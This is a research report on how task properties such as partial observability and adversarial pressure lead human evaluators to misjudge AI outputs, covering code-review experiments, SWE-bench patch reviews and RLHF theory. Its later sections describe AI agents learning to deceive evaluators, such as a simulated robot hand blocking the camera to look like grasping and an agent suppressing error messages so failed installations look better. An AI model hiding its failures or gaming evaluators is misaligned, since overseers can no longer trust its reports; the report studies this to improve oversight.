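# Which properties of a task make human evaluators misjudge AI work

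## The five properties and how evaluator error is measured

People review AI-written code before merging it, read AI reports before forwarding them, and grade AI answers that developers then use to train the next model. In this report, an evaluator is a person who decides whether an AI output is right or good, and an AI evaluator is a model in that role. Evaluators approve some wrong work and reject some right work, and five properties of a task are plausible predictors of these errors. The evaluator may see only part of the relevant facts (partial observability), or someone may have shaped the work to win approval (adversarial pressure). Chance may affect the result (stochasticity), later steps may build on earlier ones (sequential dependence), and the evaluator may not know what effects an action will have (unknown dynamics).

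*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which about 74% of 86 deployed agent systems (AI systems that act through tools such as databases and file editors) relied primarily on human evaluation. The evaluator's job has also grown, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Overseers of older systems checked a single prediction or risk score. Overseers of language models must assess long texts and code that often have no single correct answer, and overseers of agents face a stream of intermediate actions that arrives faster than they can meaningfully review it.

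### The textbook classification

The five properties come from a standard way of classifying the problems that agents face. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig set it out in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They call such a problem a task environment and describe it by its performance measure (for an automated taxi, a safe, fast and legal trip), environment (roads and traffic), actuators (steering and brakes) and sensors (cameras and a speedometer).

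They then sort task environments along seven dimensions. An environment is effectively fully observable if the agent's sensors detect everything relevant to its choice of action, and partially observable if the sensors are noisy or miss part of the state. It is multiagent if it contains something whose behaviour is best described as maximising a measure that depends on what the agent does. Chess is competitive, while drivers mostly cooperate to avoid collisions. An environment is deterministic if the current state and the chosen action fix the next state, and stochastic otherwise. (According to Alex's Notes' *Task Environments*, a reader's summary of a later edition, this dimension is now called "nondeterministic", and "stochastic" covers only models with explicit probabilities.) An environment is sequential if a decision can affect all later ones, and episodic if each decision stands alone,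 as when a robot spots defective parts on an assembly line. The other three dimensions are static or dynamic, discrete or continuous, and known or unknown.

The last of these is easy to confuse with observability. Russell and Norvig point out that "known" and "unknown" strictly describe the agent's or designer's knowledge of how the environment works, not the environment itself. A solitaire player knows every rule but cannot see the face-down cards. Someone starting a new video game may see the entire state of the game on the screen but not know what the buttons do. Turning over the cards would solve the solitaire player's problem, but showing the video game player more would not help, because they have to press the buttons and see what happens. Similarly, fuller disclosure can give an evaluator missing facts, but an evaluator who doesn't know what an action leads to needs experience, a trial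 or someone who knows the rules.

Four of the five properties adopt observability, chance, sequence and the known/unknown distinction largely unchanged, and the fifth covers only the competitive side of the multiagent dimension. Leaving out discrete versus continuous probably matters little, but leaving out static versus dynamic is more of a concern. An environment is dynamic for an agent if it can change while the agent deliberates. Evaluators face such an environment when an AI agent keeps working while they read, and the resulting time pressure can accompany any of the five properties.

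Other lists of properties are possible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) names eleven characteristics that bear on how to hand over a task, including uncertainty, duration, reversibility, subjectivity and verifiability. Verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome, is nearly circular as a predictor of evaluator error, because saying that people misjudge work that is hard to validate doesn't explain why it is hard to validate. The five properties are included because they may explain that difficulty.

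### The agent's view and the evaluator's view

Russell and Norvig classify environments for the agent that acts, but the person who checks that agent's work has a different job and different information. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate a task layer, where the AI system does its work, from an oversight layer with its own task, staff, technology and organisation. In their radiology example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, and a senior radiologist audits the resulting diagnoses. They say that overseers can monitor successfully only if the relevant cues are available to them, they notice those cues, and they interpret them correctly.

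We can therefore describe the evaluator's own task environment. The performance measure is agreement between the verdict and the truth. The sensors are whatever the evaluator sees, such as a summary or a trace (the record of the agent's steps). The actuators may be just two buttons. *Intelligent Agents* includes an agent of this type, a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt and can only accept or reject them.

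A task's classification for the agent can easily differ from its classification for the evaluator. A coding agent may have read every file in a repository when its evaluator has read only one paragraph about the change. Solving a crossword involves no opponent, but if a developer trains the solver on an evaluator's approvals, the solver's behaviour maximises something that depends on the evaluator, so by the textbook's criterion the evaluator faces another agent. A fifty-step job is sequential for the agent that carries it out, but the work may be episodic for an evaluator who judges finished jobs one after another. The evaluator can also know more than the agent, as when a traveller knows their own preferences and a booking agent has to find them out.

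### One trip, five properties

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book flights and a hotel for a two-day conference in Lisbon, and checks the itinerary before the agent pays.

Partial observability means that the evaluator sees only part of what determines whether the work is good. For example, the agent booking a flight has read the fare rules in the airline's database, but the traveller sees an itinerary with times and a price and cannot tell from it that the ticket is non-refundable. Similarly, in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks that include flight bookings, a simulated user talks to the agent but cannot see the agent's exchanges with its tools.

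A task has adversarial pressure when someone selects outputs, trains a model to produce them, or argues for them to win approval, whether or not the outputs are right. Suppose the developer trained the booking agent on travellers' approvals, and travellers tended to approve itineraries with a low headline price. Training then favours itineraries that lead with the fare and leave out the baggage charge, even if nobody intended this. Unlike in ordinary cases of missing information, what is missing tends to be whatever omission most helps to win a wrong approval.

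Stochasticity means that the same decision can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a booking includes a tight connection in Madrid that works nine days out of ten. If the traveller has a speech to give on the first morning, a one-in-ten risk of missing it may make the booking a poor choice, yet a traveller who judges the booking by how the journey went will approve it nine times in ten.

A task has sequential dependence when later steps build on earlier ones, so an early error changes what follows. Suppose an agent booking a conference trip misreads the conference date at the start. It books the flight for the wrong week, then a hotel to match the flight, then an airport transfer to match both. A traveller who compares the hotel dates with the flight dates will find that they match, because every booking is based on the same wrong date.

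Finally, the traveller decides to go out by train and use only the return flight. The full ticket is on the screen and nothing random is involved, but the traveller does not know that many airlines cancel the return leg when a passenger skips the outbound one. This is an example of unknown dynamics, where the evaluator does not know what effects an action or plan will have. If the traveller had known the rule but could not see which type of ticket the agent had bought, the problem would have been partial observability instead.

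A single task can have several of these properties, and they can still be separated. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench's tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, a formal model in which an agent acts on a state it cannot fully see. The hidden state consists of the database and the simulated customer's circumstances. Tools change the database deterministically, but the customer's replies are random because a simulator samples them, so hidden information affects both parts of the task while chance affects only the customer's part.

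Russell and Norvig note that a deterministic environment may appear stochastic to an agent that sees only part of it. For example, a traveller who blames a failed booking on bad luck may not have seen the cause.

### Counting mistaken verdicts

An evaluator error is a verdict that disagrees with the best available ground truth. Ground truth is the standard researchers score verdicts against, and it may be a full test suite, a resolved event or the judgment of an expert panel with no time limit. For τ-bench it is largely the final state of the database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) states that an agent succeeds if and only if the database matches the expected outcome. The definition includes "best available" because ground truth can be wrong. *τ-bench* itself warns that a full score may not be sufficient for success, because an agent might process a return without the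 explicit confirmation that the policy demands. An evaluator who rejected that episode would be right, but the rejection would be counted as an error.

The two possible errors need separate rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves. The false negative rate is the share of right outputs that the evaluator rejects. Take 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and an evaluator who approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The evaluator wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 and wrongly approves 8 of the 20, which makes 16 mistaken verdicts. In general, if p is the share of right outputs,

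share of mistaken verdicts = p × false negative rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

If the AI system improves until 95 of the 100 outputs are right, and both of the evaluator's error rates stay the same, the evaluator wrongly rejects 9.5 outputs on average and wrongly approves 2, so the total falls to 11.5. The evaluator's accuracy rises from 84% to 88.5%, though they are no better at catching errors and still approve four in ten wrong outputs.

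| Right outputs per 100 | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs approved | Mistaken verdicts | Mistaken verdicts if someone approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 95 | 9.5 | 2 | 11.5 | 5 |

The last column shows that the total can be misleading. When 95 of 100 outputs are correct, a person who approves everything unread makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the evaluator who checks the outputs.

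The invented rates are plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI evaluator's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. If unflagged ratings count as approved, the experts had a false positive rate of 56% and a false negative rate of 10%.

The assumption that both rates stay the same is more doubtful. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes with help from a mock model that drew a box around its suggestion. The researchers set the model's accuracy at levels from 50% to 95%. When accuracy was very high, participants became less likely to notice the model's errors.

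Research on visual search is consistent with this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 effects from 29 publications on searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or abnormalities in medical scans. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent" (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. In the terms used here, missing an error in an AI output is a false positive. Suppose rarer errors raise the example evaluator's false positive rate from 40% to 60% and lower the false negative rate from 10% to 5%. With 95 right outputs and five wrong ones, total mistakes drop to 7.75, but the evaluator accepts three of the wrong outputs instead of two.

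Adding more evaluators does not necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes did worse as the groups grew because most voters made the same mistake. A panel's judgment can therefore also be unreliable as ground truth.

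In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to the oversight of AI outputs. The theory separates two things that changed or stayed the same in these studies. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right from wrong outputs, and the criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before giving one answer rather than the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy alone can hide a shift in the criterion.

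For the evaluator in the example, sensitivity is z(0.90) − z(0.40), or about 1.53, where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Another evaluator with the same sensitivity but no leaning towards approval would approve about 78% of right outputs and 22% of wrong ones. On the same 80 right and 20 wrong outputs, the second evaluator would make about 22 mistakes instead of 16, but would approve only four or five wrong outputs instead of eight. Which evaluator is better depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same framework to people who take advice from an AI system, and finds that a readiness to accept the advice improves accuracy when the system is more accurate than the person. That result treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they rarely are in safety work.

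A property of the task could make evaluators worse at telling good work from bad, or it could shift their threshold for approval, which raises one error rate (approving bad work or rejecting good work) and lowers the other. Reporting both rates lets readers distinguish these effects.

Evaluators are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts they hold with 80% confidence are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes this from discrimination, which requires knowing which items are wrong as well as the average error rate. A person who called each of the 100 outputs in the first example "80% likely to be right" would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which were wrong. The paper gives the example of a simulated AI model whose confidence is well calibrated but separates right from wrong answers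 only moderately well. Cutting that model's error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers.

The two can improve together. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured both in people's confidence in AI answers and found that both improved when people saw a type of explanation that reflected the model's own confidence.

### Changing one property at a time

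A property predicts evaluator error if changing only that property changes the false positive rate or the false negative rate. In the trip example, two groups of evaluators could check the same 100 itineraries, but only one group would get the fare rules. If the false positive rate were 40% without the rules and 20% with them, the missing information would be responsible, because nothing else differed. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) apply the same principle to tests of AI systems. The task, environment and agent can all vary, so an experimenter typically has to control two of them to see the effect of the third.

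A comparison of whole domains does not meet this standard. Suppose evaluators erred more often on forecasts than on code. A reviewer can often run a program and get the same result twice, whereas a forecast concerns an event that has not happened yet, depends partly on chance, and may rest on facts that nobody has. Several of the five properties therefore differ between the two domains. So do the evaluators, the difficulty of the tasks, and the ground truth, which is a test suite for code and a resolved event for forecasts. A reader cannot tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed to the errors.

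It could mislead even when no property affects the evaluator's error rates. If 95% of the code and 50% of the forecasts were right, the evaluator from the worked example would make 11.5 mistakes per hundred on code and 25 on forecasts, with the same two error rates on both. Thórisson and colleagues argue that results from different tasks can't be compared without a way to relate the tasks on their key dimensions, and that AI research has no general theory that provides one.

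Two experiments that were not about the five properties used better designs, because they manipulated the factors they drew conclusions about. Matzen and colleagues used simulated model outputs because a real model's mistakes might fall on images that differ systematically from the ones it gets right, making it impossible to tell whether participants were reacting to the mistake or to the image. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. They varied the share of cancerous cells among the images that came with feedback (20% or 50%), and separately varied whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability. Balanced feedback reduced the number of missed cancerous cells, and the researchers could attribute the change to the feedback because 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous in every condition.

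Many other studies report only a correlation between a property and a high error rate. If evaluators do badly on long agent traces, for instance, the cause may be the length itself, the greater amount of work they don't see, or a larger share of wrong outputs among long jobs. Such correlations are still evidence, though weaker. Results from AI evaluators are also weaker evidence about human evaluators, since a model may not fail where a person would.

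The ideal experiment would vary all five properties independently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends such factorial designs for the components of agent systems, along with experiments that measure whether a person detects a planted error. With two levels per property, a full design has 32 conditions. Estimating a false positive rate near 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 independent verdicts on wrong outputs in each condition, or nearly 3,000 in total, plus the verdicts on right outputs. No known study has attempted this with human evaluators, so the evidence on each property has to come from narrower experiments and from comparisons in which other things also changed.

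## Code review: errors when the code is visible and repeatable

Reviewing a small program is about as close as any evaluation task comes to lacking all five properties. Evaluators can read every line, and the program gives the same result each time it runs on the same input. A single function involves no long chain of earlier steps, and the rules of the programming language are public. If people often misjudge code under these conditions, evaluators can err without any of the five properties, though each could still make errors more common.

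In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each task, they asked the agent to write one function, such as one that adds up members' charges. Participants could reread the full requirements, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The function also had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over. Participants could not see what the checks tested, but the instructions said that they covered only basic functionality.

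The researchers controlled the agent's code. The code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, an error that the available checks don't catch. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they resolved the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

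The gap between silent and visible defects doesn't show how much the warning helped, because the bugs were different too. In a task about class timetables, for example, the silent version merged classes that it should have kept apart, while the visible version returned nothing. The researchers also chose silent defects that would pass the checks, so the study shows that people often miss errors of this kind, but not how often these errors occur in ordinary AI-written code. Choosing defects this way is a mild form of adversarial pressure, and a stronger form can arise when developers train models to pass simple tests.

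### A bug at a boundary

The timetable task was to write a function that merges overlapping class times in the same room. Classes that only share a boundary, such as one ending at 10:00 and the next starting at 10:00, do not overlap and must stay separate. The agent's code merged them because it checked whether the next start time was earlier than or equal to the current end time, when it should have checked only whether it was earlier.

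| Two classes in one room | Correct result | Result from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:30–11:30 | Two slots | Two slots |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 | Two slots | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |

The correct and defective versions differ only when one class starts at the moment another ends. The checks missed that case, so they passed. The faulty comparison was on the screen the whole time, and anyone who ran the example in the last row would have seen the error, but only one of 12 participants resolved it.

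By contrast, nine of 12 resolved the silent defect in the billing task, where the code ignored refunds, so a fully refunded charge still counted toward the balance. This defect may have been easier to find because the task distinguished charges, refunds and cancellations, and a person who tried each kind in turn would come across it.

### Noticing a defect and fixing it

Few participants relied on the automatic checks alone. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they also evaluated the code in at least one other way. In 23 tasks this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they examined a risk connected to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Five times they had that evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

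In the remaining 30 tasks, participants recognised the defect this way. They fixed it in 26 of them, and fixed two more defects by other routes. Overall, participants noticed about 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 (39%), so most of the unfixed defects were ones they had not noticed. They therefore took about 55% of the silently defective functions to be correct as the agent delivered them, slightly less than the 61% that were still wrong at the end.

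Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the defect. More time did not always help. Participants spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes against 6.1) but were far less likely to find the defect in the timetable task.

Python proficiency mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants.

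Task order may also have affected how often participants resolved silent defects. They resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The tasks were unrelated, so any effect must have come from the participants' state of mind. But only six people contributed to the lower figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The rate was almost the same for all silent defects that came before a visible failure (39%) as for all those that came after one (40%).

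Participants improved after the researchers showed them their results halfway through. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to check the code in the second half, but they recognised more of the defects. Some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning that the study contained traps.

### Approving wrong code and rejecting right code

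*Looks Fine to Me* gives no false negative rate, since participants submitted a final version rather than accepting or rejecting the agent's code. Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result doesn't meet a condition. Participants had to assume the function was right and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

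Participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. The researchers noticed this gap during early analysis of a study about something else, so it would be worth repeating the test with the gap as its main question.

One of the functions returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it expected [1, 1] and raised an error on this correct result. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it.

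Signal detection theory helps to separate two explanations for the high false positive rate. The programmers' sensitivity was z(0.739) − z(0.510), or about 0.6, compared with 1.53 for the invented evaluator in the previous section. An evaluator with this sensitivity and no leaning towards approval would approve about 62% of correct assertions and 38% of incorrect ones. A readiness to approve therefore accounts for some of the wrong approvals, but these programmers were also poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. (This calculation is rough because it pools people and assertions that differed a great deal.)

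Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or use of language models predicted accuracy. This fits poorly with the results by proficiency in *Looks Fine to Me*. The tasks may explain the difference, since checking an assertion is a logic puzzle that most programmers rarely face, but the small groups of beginners and advanced programmers could also have produced a misleading trend.

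### Explanations and critiques

One response is to give evaluators help from another model, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it trained a model to write critiques of code for them. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. The developers considered most of the AI-reported issues valid, and they tended to look at the places the AI review pointed to rather than search the rest of the code. A critique that overlooks a silent defect could therefore make people less likely to find it.

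Kaufman and Murali tested a simpler kind of help, a comment that explains the assertion in plain English. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. Vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, led to lower accuracy than exact ones. Participants were right 54% of the time with vague comments and 63% of the time with none, yet the vague comments raised their confidence from 3.99 to 4.25.

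Critiques could still be useful despite these results. A concrete example on which the code fails would be much easier to check than a comment that restates what the code does. In the timetable task, if a critic had supplied the two back-to-back classes, the participant would have had little to do except run the code on them.

### Patches that pass the tests

In working software projects, developers usually submit a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Many developers say they are wary of pull requests written by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human-written one. Respondents were also less inclined to accept test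 coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written code.

People may not review code the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues also point to repository studies in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. One of these, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed because it could not distinguish unread changes from those someone had read and silently approved. Laboratory studies have the same ambiguity, since a person who doesn't comment on a bug may have missed it or thought it too minor to mention.

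Passing tests is evidence that a patch works. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects, a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests for that issue. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were incorrect. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stricter set of tests rejects 18.6% of 14,446 passing patches from 39 agents. An evaluator who approved every passing patch would therefore usually be right, but would approve every defect the tests missed.

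Maintainers reject many more patches than that. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for bugs or damage to other code, but others for style or project standards, so the rejections don't show that half of the patches were broken. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing who had written them, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers probably apply different standards at different times, which would make a decision to merge a poor ground truth for correctness and the 32% rejection rate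 an unreliable measure of false negatives. The maintainers also could not run the projects' normal automatic tests, which made the reviews less realistic.

Records from one company offer some reassurance about AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written ones were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be followed within a week by a bug fix from that developer, but also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the developers seem to have been busier in general, rather than busy repairing mistakes in the AI-written code. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not tell whether a fix concerned the code in the earlier pull request. It is also weak evidence of how many defects reviewers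 miss in either kind of code.

### Missing requirements

A reviewer who can see every line of code may still not know everything the code is supposed to do. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had the full requirements, so missing requirements cannot explain their errors. In real projects, however, written issue descriptions are often incomplete.

In experiments, AI evaluators have approved code that broke industry conventions, although these results do not show how often people would make the same mistake. Zietsman (2026) asked a Claude model to review short functions that each broke a convention of a particular industry. One function interpolated interest rates between two dates along a straight line, although the market convention is to use a logarithmic scale. The code was otherwise sound, and the model declared it correct in all five runs. In another test, four models from several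 companies all missed a rule about which medical codes can appear as a main diagnosis.

These experiments were very small, and the errors were planted. At first, the description attached to each function stated the convention, so the model could compare the code with it. Zietsman had to remove the conventions from the descriptions to test what the model would do without them.

In a larger test by Shen and colleagues, three Claude models each reviewed 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. Of these patches, 55 were wrong, and most of those passed the benchmark's own tests but failed the stricter ones. The models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting, even when the setting made them check more. But when one of the three models separately compared the issues with the stricter tests, it judged that in 32 of the 55 cases the issue might not require the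 behaviour that the failing test checked. Some of the approvals counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to validate one particular change, not every acceptable solution. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels and changed 11, eight of them from "wrong" to "correct". If the ground truth is this uncertain for code, error rates measured on less clear-cut tasks deserve at least as much caution.

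### Predicting errors within one type of task

The six tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* are almost identical on the five properties. In each, a participant with a complete set of requirements checked a single repeatable function. A prediction based only on these properties would give all six the same rate, but the actual rates ranged from 8% to 75%.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
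|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
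| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

With only about 12 people per task, chance would produce some of this spread, but probably not all of it. A chi-squared test on the six counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, though this ignores that most participants contributed two results. After allowing for sampling error, the underlying rates have a standard deviation of roughly 18 percentage points.

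The assertions also differed in both difficulty and the kind of error they produced. Two small Python functions from the same collection show this. For the function that finds common items, errors were mostly false positives, as participants tended to approve both the correct assertion (92%) and the incorrect one (90%). For the function that deals with matching parentheses, errors were mostly false negatives. Participants tended to reject both assertions, and only 18% recognised the correct one as correct. Each figure is based on around 14 people, but the difference is large.

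One possible explanation is how easily an evaluator can match the code to the requirement. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud, and found that the easier assertions were generally ones people could compare with the documentation clause by clause. Such a comparison makes a missing condition obvious, but not a subtle mistake inside a condition. This would fit the contrast between the refund and timetable defects. The similar rates for the equipment and waiting list tasks may also be relevant, since those tasks contained nearly the same mistake.

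Two larger experiments varied other features. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano et al., 2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. They were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but labeling the revision as human or AI work made no detectable difference. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill et al., 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated the same four pieces of code under different labels. Disclosing the use of AI had no detectable effect, but the engineers rated code lower when the label named a junior author. An evaluator's opinion of code evidently depends on more than the code, although a rating is not a judgment of whether the code is correct.

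Researchers comparing types of task also need to account for the spread within each type. A study that used the timetable task to represent one type and the billing task to represent another would find a difference of 67 percentage points, even though both tasks have the same five properties. Recruiting more participants would not fix this. If tasks within each type vary by about 18 points, a comparison based on three tasks per type has a standard error of about 15 points from the choice of tasks alone. With ten tasks per type, it would still be about 8 points.

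## Partial observability: judging work from an incomplete view

Many evaluators see much less of the work than the programmers in the code review experiments, who could read every line they judged. In one robotics experiment, people watched flat video of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback on its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object because, from the camera's angle, this looked like grasping. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to illustrate a weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If evaluators don't see everything that determines whether the work is good, their ratings can't reliably measure its quality.

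Casper and colleagues classed the problem as tractable, meaning that developers could address it with better methods and still use RLHF. A year later, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) showed mathematically what happens if developers ignore it.

### How the evaluator fills in what is missing

Lang and colleagues describe an agent's run as a sequence of states, written s. For an agent that installs software, the states might describe the computer after each command. Every run has a return G(s), its total value to the evaluator.

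The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and several different runs may produce the same log. The evaluator therefore forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability for each run s′ that might lie behind the log. They value the log at the average return of those runs, weighted by their belief:

G_obs(s) = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

In RLHF, evaluators often compare two runs and choose the better one. The model assumes that they usually choose the run with the higher observed return, but sometimes make mistakes:

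probability of choosing s over t = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (G_obs(s) − G_obs(t))))

β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run that looks better. If the two runs look equally good, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either.

Lang and colleagues then define two errors:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A run that looks worth 5 points but is worth 3 has an overestimation error of 2 and an underestimation error of 0.

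These quantities measure how far off a judgment is, whereas false positive and false negative rates count mistaken verdicts. The model still bears directly on those rates, because when a good run and a bad run produce the same log, the evaluator has no basis for treating them differently. Someone who approves 70% of such logs will approve 70% of the bad runs and reject 30% of the good ones. However careful the evaluator is, their sensitivity to the difference between good and bad runs is zero in these cases.

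### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics card driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. The evaluator reads a log of the results. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to its command, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

Suppose the driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts 1 more, because the evaluator would want to know about it. An evaluator who finds no message about CUDA thinks the agent is equally likely to have never tried or to have hidden a failure.

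| What happens after the driver installation | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the agent shows the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| The agent stops without trying | None | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | None | −5 | −2 |

The last two runs produce the same log, so the evaluator gives both a score of −2, the average of 1 and −5. The hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, yet it looks better than the failure the agent reported. With β set to 1, the evaluator would prefer the hidden failure to the reported one 88% of the time, compared with 27% if they could see what had happened.

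Now suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that shows its errors earns 3.5 points on average, which is also what it appears to earn. An agent that hides them earns 3 points on average but appears to earn 4.5. RLHF would therefore train the agent to hide errors.

With these values, hiding errors looks better than reporting them unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. Even a suspicious evaluator who is 80% sure would rate the silent log at −3.8 points, slightly better than the −4 for an error message.

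The evaluator's belief may have been correct when training began, if half of the silent logs then came from agents that had stopped and half from hidden failures. The evaluator would underrate each stop by 3 points and overrate each hidden failure by 3, so the errors would cancel on average. As training rewards hiding, more of the silent logs come from hidden failures, until all of them do. An evaluator who still assumes a 50% chance of a hidden failure then overrates every one.

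Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator's judgments would be accurate on average if the evaluator knew the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) and reasoned perfectly about it. Such an evaluator could still misjudge individual runs. The systematic error in the CUDA example thus depends on both a log that leaves out failures and an outdated belief about the agent.

### Paying to make good work visible

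Partial observability can also make good work look bad. In a second example, an agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that the installation worked, but this fills the log with text the evaluator would rather not read.

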